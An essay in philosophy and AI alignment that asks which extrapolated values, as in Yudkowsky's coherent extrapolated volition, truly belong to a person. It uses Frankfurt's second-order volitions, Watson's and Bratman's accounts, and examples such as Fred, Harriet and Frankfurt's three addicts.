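# Second-order desires, valuational systems and self-governing policies as tests of which extrapolated values a person owns

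## Extrapolated values and the question of whose they are

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what that person would want after specified changes, such as knowing more, thinking for longer or having a different character. Philosophers have used the idea since at least the 1970s to explain what is good for someone. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, some researchers have proposed extrapolated values as the goal for a very powerful AI, because people often ask for things they would reject if they knew a little more. But if the changes are large enough, the resulting values may no longer be the original person's, and anyone who proposes to serve people by serving their extrapolated values needs a way to tell when that has happened.

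A person owns an attitude when it represents their own standpoint and does not merely occur in them. Someone can have a craving, for example, that they reject. Philosophers of action have argued for half a century about what makes an attitude a person's own in ordinary people, and their answers are the natural place to look for a test that might also work on extrapolated versions of people.

### Fred's diamond

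In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduces extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A, but the diamond he wants is in box B. Yudkowsky states the problem in several ways: Fred will be disappointed, he will predictably wish he had picked B, he wanted the box with the diamond and chose A only because of a guess, and he would have chosen B had he known one simple fact. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while asking for box A. All four statements agree here, which makes the case look simpler than it is. The first two concern how Fred will feel afterwards,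 and the last two concern what he wanted, or would have chosen, at the time. When the extrapolation also changes Fred's character, the later feelings no longer belong to quite the same person who wanted the diamond.

In a harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a "Friendly AI", one that benefits humanity, should look like. To answer it, he would have to learn whole disciplines and new skills, discover moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. This education would take years, and it could produce different Freds who would write different programs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognize these future Freds, who would have rejected so much of what his people believe. Still, some of today's Fred's wishes bear directly on the question.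 For example, he would not want an AI to cover the solar system in paperclips, even though he has never heard of paperclips or the solar system.

Yudkowsky offers some admittedly ad hoc measures of how reliable an extrapolation is. Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict it more precisely, your volition about bananas has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

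These measures affect how much the AI may do. Yudkowsky wants all of them to weaken instructions to act ("do this") much faster than prohibitions ("don't do that"). If there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

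Distance comes closest of the three to measuring ownership, but the two are different. People readily agree to flattering accounts of what they want, and a conviction that is fully someone's own at sixty may have made no sense to them at twenty. This difference matters little between humans, because Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stop extrapolating at the point where the friend would stop agreeing. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should go no further. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that explained to Fred why his wish was deadly, and then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, would be little different from a murder weapon. An AI working at medium distance therefore has to proceed without the present agreement that a human helper would need from Fred.

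### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the wishes that people's extrapolated selves would agree on. In what he calls poetic terms, it is what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". He says the AI should act where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere, with those wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted".

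The example of the boxes illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster applies to a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would find and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear if he thought for another week. Yudkowsky uses the phrase to include thinking better. He includes growing up together because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently from one who lived among others, and because he hopes social life contributes to niceness.

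The remaining clauses mostly concern how to combine different people's wishes. Where humanity's future depends on decisions nobody has made yet, the AI should leave the options open. Coherence takes account of how strong and clear wishes are, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a muddled one held by 60%. The clause "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky thought of CEV as a starting point for finding out what lasting arrangement people would want, and that arrangement might be nothing like CEV.

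Questions of ownership arise even for a single person, before different people's values are combined. They are sharpest in the wish clause ("more the people we wished we were") and the clause about extrapolating as we wish.

### Fred and Steve

To explain the wish clause Yudkowsky tells another story about Fred. In the short version Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve and consciously holds that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on his behalf would not be helping Fred, Yudkowsky writes. (He would not kill Steve in any case, he adds. He is asking only whether it would count as help.)

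In the longer version, Fred has decided to murder Steve and justifies it on the grounds that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. This is a rationalization, and his real motive is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Celestial beings are a myth of his people, but Yudkowsky stipulates that even after Fred learned this, his desire to be free of hatred would deepen over the years. He also stipulates that a Fred with less hatred would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and he rates this a medium-distance extrapolation.

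The case is persuasive partly because several of its features support the same verdict. Fred is wrong about his own motive, and killing from hatred breaks a principle he already holds. He also wishes he were without hatred, and the Fred who is without it condemns the plan. Learning his real motive might stop him without any change of character, so the verdict supports the wish clause less than it first seems to. A cleaner test, which the essay doesn't include, would be a Fred who knows he hates Steve, has no principle against acting on it, and just wishes he were a gentler man.

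Yudkowsky's general point is that "we may want things we don't want to want". Philosophers describe this by distinguishing first-order desires, which are for something other than one's own desires, such as cake, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some desire. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give three examples. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about the psychology of altruism and wishes he desired to help others as most people apparently do. Ryan has lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he had it back. Such cases lead Muehlhauser and Helm to suggest that perhaps we should build a world to suit the values we would have if, among other things, we had more of the desires we want to have, rather than build it to suit our current values.

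Yudkowsky distinguishes "human," what we are, from "humane," what we, being human, wish we were. He wants the extrapolation to capture that aspiration as well.

### What the wish does to the extrapolation

It is less clear what an AI should do once it has found such a wish. Yudkowsky's text partly supports each of three readings.

One possibility is that the wish only removes desires. The AI would remove Mary's craving for cake and consult her remaining desires. Yudkowsky supports this reading when he explains why extrapolated people might agree more than actual people do. He lists impulses that would play a smaller part in the people we wished we were, and decisions we would not want our extrapolated volitions to include. On this reading, the clause adds nothing to Mary, and the ownership question is which of her present desires the AI may remove. That may be too limited, because it does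 nothing for Anthony, who has no underlying concern for others to uncover. It also fits poorly with one of Yudkowsky's own examples, in which someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City would, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia, a choice that is hard to explain by removing desires alone.

The wish might instead set a direction of change. "More" is a comparative, and in reply to a reader Yudkowsky speaks of extrapolating people "in the direction of" becoming more who they wished they were. The AI takes the initial direction from the person's present judgment, and the extrapolation has to start from "the foothills of your current self". Fred becomes somewhat less hateful, and this gentler Fred may have further ideas about whom to become, so nobody has to picture the end in advance. But each step can alter the man who judges the next one, so the values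 have to remain Fred's through a series of changes. Even if Fred accepts each step at the time, the Fred who started might not accept the last. Yudkowsky warns that extrapolating the wish to be better may add considerable distance and could end in something too powerful and alien for us to comprehend.

The wish may instead describe a person Fred would like to be, in which case the AI works out what that person wants. This reading best fits the description of humaneness as "that which, being human, we wish we were". But Fred's ideal, taken literally, is a being of pure energy, and there is no such being to consult. More ordinary ideals have gaps too. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) considers AI advisers that coach users towards their "aspirational selves". The adviser models the user both as they are and as they wish to be, and gives whatever advice seems likeliest to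 bring the two closer together. Lang points out that the wished-for self may be incomplete, or so romantic that it contradicts itself. It also rarely stays the same over time, so the adviser must either follow the latest aspiration or keep to the values the user started with. Where the wish is incomplete, somebody or something other than the user has to fill it in, and it would take an argument to show that what they add belongs to the user.

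The direction reading probably fits the essay as a whole best, though Yudkowsky never chooses between the readings. The example of Fred and Steve doesn't distinguish between them, since Steve lives under all of them.

### Which desires a person wants counted

The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" adds a separate filter. Yudkowsky explains that a person's volition should take into account only those desires and aspects of personality that the person would want it to. Before working out Fred's extrapolated volition, the AI has to answer the question "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?"

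Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting it counted. A woman might enjoy her rivalry with her sister and have no wish to lose it, but be appalled if an AI gave it any weight in arranging the world. A man might wish he were less attached to the village where he grew up, yet want people to respect the attachment for as long as he has it. The wish clause would leave the rivalry intact but weaken the attachment, whereas the filter would exclude the rivalry and count the attachment. This is because the wish clause changes the person whose wants the AI consults, while the filter takes the person as they are and excludes some of their wants.

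Yudkowsky gives a starker case in a comment on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an absolutely great idea. An AI could know this, and know how overpowering the craving would be, but he does not want that knowledge to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather the AI judge possible future experiences by his current values than empathize with every self he might become and give each one's cravings full weight.

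A later restatement on the wiki Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, drops the wish clause. It extrapolates an individual in three main directions: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more "reflectivity", which means greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control. The example for self-knowledge is someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they do so out of the goodness of their heart. If they were shown a printout of their own emotions, they would see a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. This case resembles that of Fred and Steve, but it involves no wish to be better. Self-control is different because some part of the self has to do the controlling. As the page acknowledges in a parenthesis, this raises the question of "which parts of the self normatively get to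 control which other parts", so replacing the wish with self-control leaves the ownership question unresolved.

### Correcting a belief and changing a character

CEV is closely related to idealizing subjectivism, the view in moral philosophy that something is valuable for a person because a suitably idealized version of that person would value it. On this view, friendship is good for you because your idealized self would value it. The opposite explanation is that well-informed people value friendship because they can see it is good, much as a working thermometer registers heat that is there anyway. Muehlhauser and Helm place CEV broadly among what philosophers call "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value, alongside work by Richard Brandt (1979) and Peter Railton (1986).

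One can favour CEV without holding any such view. As another commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argued, theories of that kind usually try to say what the good is, while CEV tries to approximate it in a workable way. The idealizing subjectivist needs an account of ownership more urgently. If a surgeon rewired Fred to care only about stamps, someone who believes in independent facts about value could say that the surgery made Fred worse at detecting them. The idealizing subjectivist cannot appeal to such facts and must find something else wrong with the surgery as an idealization, most obviously that the love of stamps is not Fred's.

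Nobody makes that complaint about Fred's diamond. In his LessWrong comment, Yudkowsky describes the basic operation as separating a person's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, from their beliefs about the world, replacing those beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones, and running the decision again. Under this operation, a person about to drink a glass of bleach turns out to want water. They were already thirsty and wanted to stay alive, so the correction only changes which glass they choose. In the same way, Fred's desire for the diamond makes the extrapolated choice of box B his own.

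Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, and new considerations may change what people want for its own sake as well as how they pursue it. In Arbital's example, a person bent on revenge against the Capulet family could give it up after a long conversation about what revenge does to civilizations. He might learn that revenge won't bring him something else he was after, or he might just stop wanting it. Cases like this begin to raise doubt about whether the extrapolated values are his own.

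A change of character alters a person's ends directly, so we can no longer justify the result by the old ends. Yudkowsky tries to solve this problem by appealing to regret. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would see Fred's predictable regret after losing his hatred as analogous to his predictable regret on learning that the diamond was in box B, and we would call the Steve case a short-distance extrapolation.

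The comparison between Fred's choice of box A and his plan to murder Steve is weaker than it looks. Fred regrets choosing box A by the standard of a desire he had when he chose. Without his hatred, he would regret the murder plan by standards that the modification itself had strengthened. If he were made more hateful instead, he would predictably regret having let Steve live. Either modified Fred would look back in horror, so we can't use the horror to decide which modification to trust. But Fred wished to be less hateful and did not wish to be more hateful, so the argument rests on that wish, and on whether it is his own in some way that the hatred is not.

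### Identity, correctness and benefit

Whether the extrapolated Fred is the same person as Fred is a question of personal identity, and answering it won't settle which values Fred owns. Fred's repressed desire to kill Steve occurs in him, but he doesn't own it, so belonging to the same person isn't enough for ownership. It may not be necessary either. Even if a Fred with fifty more years of education would be a different person, today's Fred might find in that man's values exactly what he had been trying to work out, and be glad to have him speak on his behalf.

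Whether extrapolated values are correct is a separate question from whether a person owns them. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents extrapolation as an account of what is right, and it tries to preserve the intuition that taking a pill that changes what you think is right does not change what is right. A pill that filled a cruel man with kindness might give him better values that were not his own. Cruelty, meanwhile, can be entirely a person's own. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay treats it as a real possibility that most people's extrapolated volitions would be selfish enough to permit the creation and torture of innocent sentient beings, and some people may have no wish to be better. A test of ownership that assigned such values to the people who hold them would not be faulty for that reason, though the result might give an AI an excellent reason not to serve those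 values.

Finally, satisfying a value that someone owns may not be good for them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes an AI that follows a person's instructions from one that follows their intentions, their revealed preferences (those their behaviour shows), their ideal preferences, their interests or their values, and notes that what a person intends and what is good for them can differ. Arbital, discussing how to help people whose pizza preferences are inconsistent, suggests that giving vegetarians pepperoni because it would taste best to them does not seem helpful. They would enjoy the pepperoni, but their refusal to eat it is still their own. A hunger striker's refusal to eat can also be their own, even though it does them far more harm.

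Idealizing subjectivists will resist separating these completely, because they think a person's good depends on what a suitably idealized self would value. But they then have to define "suitably idealized" in a way that excludes the stamp surgeon, and an account of ownership is one way to do that.

### Three accounts of what makes a desire one's own

Fred hates Steve but wishes he didn't. CEV gives the wish priority over the hatred, and most readers will too. But the wish is also a state of mind, and Fred may have picked it up from a sermon as casually as he picked up the hatred. Philosophers use "identification" for whatever a person does, or whatever is true of them, that makes an attitude their own. Three American philosophers have given influential accounts of identification, all about ordinary people acting on desires they actually have.

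For Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own when they have a second-order volition that supports it, meaning they want that desire to move them to act. Gary Watson counts a desire as the person's own when it agrees with their judgments about what is best to do. Those judgments come from the person's factual beliefs combined with a set of considerations that Watson calls their valuational system. For Michael Bratman, a desire represents a person's own standpoint when a self-governing policy supports treating it as a reason in deliberation. Such policies are standing intentions about which desires or considerations to treat as reasons.

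## Frankfurt's second-order volitions as a test of ownership

Harry Frankfurt published his account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) alongside his own criticism of it. Frankfurt asked what distinguishes persons from other creatures with desires, and when a person's will is free. He wasn't addressing which of someone's possible future values belong to them, but his answer depends on the difference between having a desire and siding with it, and Fred seems to have his hatred of Steve without siding with it.

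### Wanting a desire to prevail

Frankfurt uses "want" and "desire" very broadly. In his usage, people can want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing it, and even while sincerely believing they don't. They can also want it and much prefer something else. Fred's repressed desire to murder Steve therefore counts as a desire.

A person's will, in Frankfurt's sense, is only the desire that gets them to act, or would if they acted. It can differ from what they intend. Someone may firmly intend to spend the evening working but watch television instead because the desire to work was weaker, in which case their will was to watch television.

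People also have desires about their desires, and Frankfurt separates two kinds with the example of a physician who gives psychotherapy to narcotics addicts. The physician thinks he would help his patients more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He wants a real craving that inclines him to some extent to take the drug, not just the sensations. But he doesn't want to take it, so he wants the craving not to move him to act. He may have no desire for the drug at present, and if he expects to acquire one, he may sensibly make sure he can't act on it.

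A man may want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Having the desire isn't enough for him, since he could have it all afternoon while doing something else. He wants it to prevail. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition and points out that it presupposes the desire it favours, since you can't want your desire to work to move you unless you already want to work. The physician, by contrast, can wish for a desire he doesn't have.

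In Frankfurt's view, having second-order volitions makes someone a person, and second-order desires like the physician's are not enough. He calls a creature without such volitions a wanton. A wanton may be clever, may deliberate about how to get what it wants, and may even have desires about its desires, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Frankfurt admits that refusing to call such a creature a person is somewhat arbitrary.

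### Three addicts

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three drug addicts who share the same physiological condition and whose cravings always win.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has tried everything he can think of to overcome his desire for the drug. Frankfurt grants that both desires are literally the addict's, and that the addict satisfies a desire of his own whichever one he acts on. But by forming a second-order volition, the addict makes one of them "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other, so he can sensibly say that the force moving him to take the drug isn't his.

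The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would do what he could to bring it back. He couldn't resist it even if he wanted to, so Frankfurt doesn't think his will is free. Yet he takes the drug freely, because he wants the craving to move him, and in that way he has made it his own.

The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling one, and may plan carefully to get the drug. But it has never occurred to him to ask which of his desires he wants to act on, and he doesn't care which one prevails. Frankfurt won't call him neutral, since that would suggest he had considered both desires and found them equally acceptable.

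These cases suggest a test for extrapolation: an extrapolated value belongs to a person if that person wants to be moved by it. For now, "that person" means the actual one, before any extrapolation. The unwilling addict doesn't own his craving, so a version of him without it could represent him well. The willing addict does own his, so an extrapolation that cured him would remove a desire he endorses. The test gives no result for the wanton. An AI that inferred values only from what people do would have trouble telling these men apart, since they all keep taking the drug.

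Frankfurt places no restriction on how people form their second-order volitions. They may do so capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, and they need not take a moral point of view. Second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. This makes the test very easy to pass. Many readers will suspect that the drug causes the willing addict's enthusiasm for his addiction, but Frankfurt's account gives them no grounds to object. The lack of restrictions also keeps unnoticed moral assumptions out of the test. A cruel man who wants his cruelty to move him owns it, which seems right.

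### Fred and Harriet

Suppose that Fred, in the longer story, wants to be moved by the desire to protect people from Steve, which he thinks is his motive. He very probably doesn't want to be moved by his real motive, hatred, since he thinks it never justifies killing. He then has a second-order volition that he thinks he is following, but his will goes against it. This describes what is wrong more exactly than saying he would regret the murder. His second-order volition also distinguishes the gentler Fred from the more hateful one, though each would look back in horror at the other's choice, because the present Fred wants to be moved by the gentler man's motives and not the hateful man's.

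The shorter story, in which Fred's desire to kill Steve is deeply repressed, is a harder case. Fred doesn't know he has the desire, so he may have no attitude towards it. He consciously believes that murder is wrong, but that belief is about murder rather than about his desire. The natural way to apply the test is to say that Fred, like most people, has a standing wish not to be moved by any murderous desires he may have. Frankfurt can allow this, since he doesn't think second-order volitions have to involve deliberation or struggle. He says some people are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind.

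The clearer case is a Fred who knows he hates Steve, has no principle against acting on the hatred, and wishes he were gentler. He may wish this about his life as a whole and still want the hatred to move him to act tonight. On Frankfurt's test, the hatred would then be his despite that wish. If he also wants the hatred not to move him tonight, it isn't his.

Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she didn't feel this way. Her wish doesn't by itself show that the malice isn't really hers, or that an idealized Harriet would be without it. She might want to be rid of it only because it is unpleasant and keeps her awake. Watson observes that people can get rid of a desire by satisfying it as well as by eliminating it, and this Harriet might be equally content with a tranquillizer or with her co-worker's dismissal. She disowns the malice in Frankfurt's sense only if she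 wants it not to move her.

### The physician and the wish clause

The physician example matters more for extrapolation than for Frankfurt's own purposes. Muehlhauser and Helm, who cite Frankfurt on second-order desires, would extrapolate people as having "more of the desires we want to have". An AI that extrapolated the physician by that formula alone would arrive at a man who craves the drug. If it then set out to satisfy his extrapolated desires, it would give him the drug. The actual physician would be appalled, since taking the drug would satisfy nothing that he now wants.

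The wish clause of CEV can go wrong in the same way, depending on what "the people we wished we were" includes. An actor might wish he were capable of murderous jealousy so that he could play Othello better, without wanting any of that jealousy to govern how the world treats his wife. Yudkowsky separately asks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition. This test would probably exclude both the craving and the jealousy, and it is closer to Frankfurt's second-order volition than the wish clause is. But the AI would have to apply it to the desires that the extrapolation creates as well as those the person started with.

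Even Muehlhauser and Helm's examples are less clear than they look. Anthony, the sociopath who wishes he desired to help others, may want to be helpful. Or, like the physician, he may be curious about what other people feel but unwilling to give any money to help them. An AI would need to find out which is true before it modeled a generous version of Anthony and acted on what that version would want.

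Anthony's case raises another difficulty. If he has no desire to help others, then on Frankfurt's definition he can't have a second-order volition in favour of it, because there is no desire for him to side with. The same goes for Ryan and his lost desire for his wife. Yet these are the people for whom the wish clause would make the most difference. The obvious remedy is to say that Anthony wants to acquire the desire and be moved by it. This seems coherent, and the test needs it, but it goes beyond Frankfurt's definition.

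Frankfurt mentions a related exception in a footnote. A man who admires another may want to be moved by whatever moves the other, without knowing what that is, and he need not already have the other man's desires. Frankfurt takes the case no further, but anyone who hopes to be moved by whatever would move a wiser version of themselves is in a similar position, and endorsement of extrapolated values may often take this form. Such an endorsement is useful because it covers values nobody has thought of yet, but it is also rather thin. If the admired man turned out to care most about collecting stamps, the admirer might withdraw his endorsement, and it isn't obvious whether he would be changing his mind or discovering that he had never endorsed being moved by that desire.

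### Wantons, infants and unexamined values

Frankfurt counts all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and he thinks adults can be more or less wanton. An infant has no second-order volitions, so the test doesn't determine which extrapolated values are the infant's, nor does it show that the infant would disown them.

Yudkowsky worries about the same people for a different reason. If an AI extrapolated infants, or people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, purely from their own volitions, it might find that they lacked the moral and social complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue. An infant might grow into a kind of super-infant, because the idea that infants are destined to become ordinary humans is in their genes and their parents, not in a six-month-old mind. Yudkowsky would prefer to let other people's extrapolated volitions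 influence the outcome. He may well be right, but other people would then have supplied the direction, and it would be misleading to call the result what the infant wanted.

Something simpler than a second-order volition may be enough for ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska holds that caring is enough to make someone a self, because it ties separate emotions together into a complex structure. A small child's attachment to her brother might then be her own, even though she has no view about her motives. Accepting this would fill much of the gap for young children, but would require giving up the claim that nobody owns a desire without a second-order volition.

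Ordinary adults have unexamined values too. Most parents have probably never asked themselves whether they want love for their children to move them. Frankfurt can still count the love as theirs, because he allows that a person can have a second-order volition without explicitly thinking about it. But something has to make it true that the parents have this volition, and the likeliest candidate is that they would be horrified by a pill that removed the love or stopped it from influencing what they did. Nobody has offered them such a pill, so an AI would already have to extrapolate a little to establish how they would react.

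### Why a desire about a desire should count for more

Even if Fred does have a second-order volition against his hatred, we still need to explain why that volition should win. Watson argues in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". A person might also not care which of his second-order desires wins, which would make him a wanton one level up. Frankfurt says that a decisive commitment leaves no room for questions about higher levels, but Watson replies that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary and doesn't explain why this desire has a special relation to the person. In his 1982 introduction, Watson suggests that Frankfurt has the explanation backwards, because a higher-order desire has authority only if the person already identifies with it, so identification can't consist in having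 one.

*Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000) distinguishes this problem of authority from the infinite regress of higher-order desires. The distinction is useful because stopping the regress at some level wouldn't show that the desire at that level should have authority over the others.

The problem is just as serious for anyone who idealizes people's values. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer, and she also wants to be rid of that desire. If the designer of an idealization procedure deletes the malice and keeps the second desire, the designer has ranked one of Harriet's desires above another, and the fact that one is about the other doesn't justify the ranking. A different designer could keep the malice and delete the second desire, producing an equally consistent Harriet who no longer objects to her malice. In CEV the ranking has large effects, because Fred's attitudes about which desires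 to include shape everything the AI works out later.

A defender of Frankfurt can reply that Watson has misdescribed the addict's conflict. The unwilling addict's craving and aversion compete over whether he takes the drug, while his second-order volition is about which of them wins. Because he has that volition, he himself can lose. According to Frankfurt, the wanton addict can neither win nor lose, because he has no identity apart from his first-order desires. On this reply, having second-order volitions just is having a point of view on one's own motives, and no further self reviews those volitions and gives them authority. Anyone who asks why the addict should side with his point of view is imagining an addict who stands outside it.

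The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* similarly argues that an agent has to regard her own conclusions about what to do as authoritative, because they would stop being her conclusions if she challenged their authority. She may be unwise to follow them, but she has no other way of making up her mind.

This is a good answer for the unwilling addict, who has put all his effort into one side. It is less convincing as an answer for every desire about another desire. In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988), the philosopher Eleonore Stump borrows Verkhovensky from Dostoyevsky's *The Possessed*. She imagines that he wants to have a desire to gamble because it will make his friends like him, and wants not to have it because getting rid of it will win Mrs. Stavrogin's admiration. Both wishes are about his desires, but both seem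 to serve an ordinary first-order desire for other people's approval, so it would be strange to treat them as the point of view from which he judges his motives.

Stump proposes a repair, drawing on Aquinas, in which someone has a second-order volition only if their own reasoning presents the motive as good in some way. Fred's wish would then have some reasoning behind it, since he sees something wrong with killing from hatred. But Stump allows the reasoning to be hasty, invalid and unconscious, so Fred could still pass even if he had taken his wish uncritically from a sermon, and Verkhovensky's thoughts about his friends would probably qualify too.

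Her repair also changes where a wish's authority comes from. If a wish counts because the person sees something good in what it favours, it matters much less that the wish is about a desire. Watson had already concluded this. He thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, without asking about their desires, and that their second-order volitions follow from the answer. Fred decides that hating Steve is no reason to kill him, so he doesn't want the hatred to move him. If this is right, a second-order volition is often good evidence of where a person stands, but an AI that found one in Fred would still need to know whether he had reached it through his own judgment.

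### Desires that people disown and still have

The authority objection is about whether second-order volitions are enough to make a desire someone's own. One can also doubt that disowning a desire is enough to stop it from being one's own. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to get drunk not to move her. Sayre-McCord and Smith argue in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that this desire may nonetheless be a central part of who she is, and that she would be disingenuous to deny it. They allow that Frankfurt may have described what people willingly own, but they think an attitude can also be recognizably someone's own in a plainer sense, whether or not she likes it.

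They propose stability as the test for this plainer sense. An attitude is a person's own if it would persist, for whatever reason, through experience, new information and reflection. Their example is a mother who is sure that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and will go on thinking so whatever anyone tells her. Her belief is thoroughly her own even though it is irrational. On this account, extrapolating a person's knowledge and reflection would partly measure ownership. If Fred's hatred survived his learning more about Steve and thinking it over, it would be his own, even if he always wished to be rid of it. If it vanished, it was never very firmly his.

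Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, gives a further reason to think that rejecting an attitude doesn't remove it from the person. He imagines a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings are important but never thinks of them spontaneously when he makes plans. He knows this, so he always goes back to check before committing to anything. His wife might appreciate the effort and still reasonably regret that he needs to make it. Scanlon thinks it is easy to confuse whether an attitude can count in our assessment of someone with whether it is fully their own, in the sense of making them who they are. Greed or envy that a man rejects and perfectly controls can still count in our assessment of him, even if he would eliminate it if he could.

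Frankfurt could accept much of this, since he agrees that the unwilling addict's craving is literally the addict's own. But if the question is what an AI should do on someone's behalf, willing ownership seems more relevant, because an alcoholic who asks for help wants help resisting the craving.

But extrapolation can add desires as well as choose among the ones a person already has. Suppose Harriet does want her malice to have no influence, and an AI following the wish clause removes it. If the malice was a stable part of her, removing it may also change her ambition, her sense of humour and her ideas about who deserves what. The resulting Harriet could want many things the actual Harriet has never considered. The actual Harriet's wish to lose her malice doesn't show that she wants to be moved by whatever a woman without it would care about.

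## Whether the actual or the idealized person does the endorsing

So far, Fred, Harriet and the addicts have judged their desires as their present selves. But extrapolation produces another version of the person, who also has desires about his desires. If Fred spends fifty years losing his hatred and getting an education, the man he becomes may endorse values that today's Fred would reject. A rule that assigns a value to Fred when "he" endorses it doesn't specify which Fred an AI should consult.

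It also matters what the AI asks a person to endorse. She can endorse a particular value, such as kindness to strangers, or she can endorse a way of arriving at values and accept its results in advance, as a supporter of trial by jury accepts verdicts she hasn't heard yet. Most people who like the idea of CEV have probably endorsed it in the second way, since nobody knows what it would produce.

### Four questions for Fred

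Suppose Fred's fifty years end with a man who cares as much about strangers' children as about his own. An AI could use four questions to test whether this value is Fred's.

We could ask today's Fred whether he wants equal concern for all children to move him. The idea appalls him. He would always feed his own children first, and he thinks a father who didn't would be a monster.

It could instead ask him about the procedure, without telling him where it leads. This time he agrees, because he wants to be rid of his hatred, respects old people who have seen a lot, and thinks that what he would want after fifty years of learning should count for more than what he wants tonight.

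The later Fred does want equal concern to move him. He finds his old partiality understandable and rather small.

But the later Fred disapproves of the procedure. His education kept him away from his family for decades, and he suspects that this would have loosened his attachment to them whatever he had read. He keeps the value because he still sees good reasons for it, but he wouldn't use the procedure to settle anyone else's values. People often look back on their upbringing like this. A woman may be grateful for her religious faith but strongly disapprove of the school that taught it to her.

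The four answers agree in easy cases. For example, Fred wants the diamond and approves of looking in the boxes to find it, both before and after he looks. When the extrapolation changes what Fred cares about, the answers can differ, and an AI can determine the result by choosing which Fred to ask and what to ask him about.

### Idealized endorsers in theories of value

The idea of an idealized endorser comes mainly from theories of what is valuable or good for someone, which weren't designed to test which values a person owns. But Sayre-McCord and Smith note that philosophers have used higher-order desires to explain both what makes a desire an agent's own and what it is for an agent to value something.

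In the simplest theory of this kind, as in Frankfurt's account, the person as they are now, rather than an idealized version of them, judges particular desires. In 1897 Bertrand Russell suggested to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge, that the good is what we desire to desire. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, reads him as making goodness for each individual depend on what that individual desires to desire.

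The philosopher David Lewis revived the idea in 1989 and added ideal conditions. According to *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), something of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains that to value a thing in this sense is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal conditions are full imaginative acquaintance, which means vividly and accurately imagining what the thing would be like. Who counts as "we" depends on how widely people share the speaker's dispositions, and if nobody else shares them, "we" means only the speaker.

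Only the single-speaker version could serve as a test of ownership. It would count equal concern as Fred's own if he would want to want it after fully imagining living with it, including worrying about the cough of a child he doesn't know as much as he worries about his own child's. He might still recoil. Lewis's ideal conditions improve Fred's imagination but don't give him fifty years of education or a gentler character, so today's Fred would recognize the man doing the endorsing.

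Frankfurt's physician wants to crave a drug because the craving would help him treat his patients. He might still want the craving after imagining it more vividly, and so pass the test, but it would be absurd to conclude that he values the drug. The obvious remedy is to count only wishes to have a desire for its own sake, which would exclude his.

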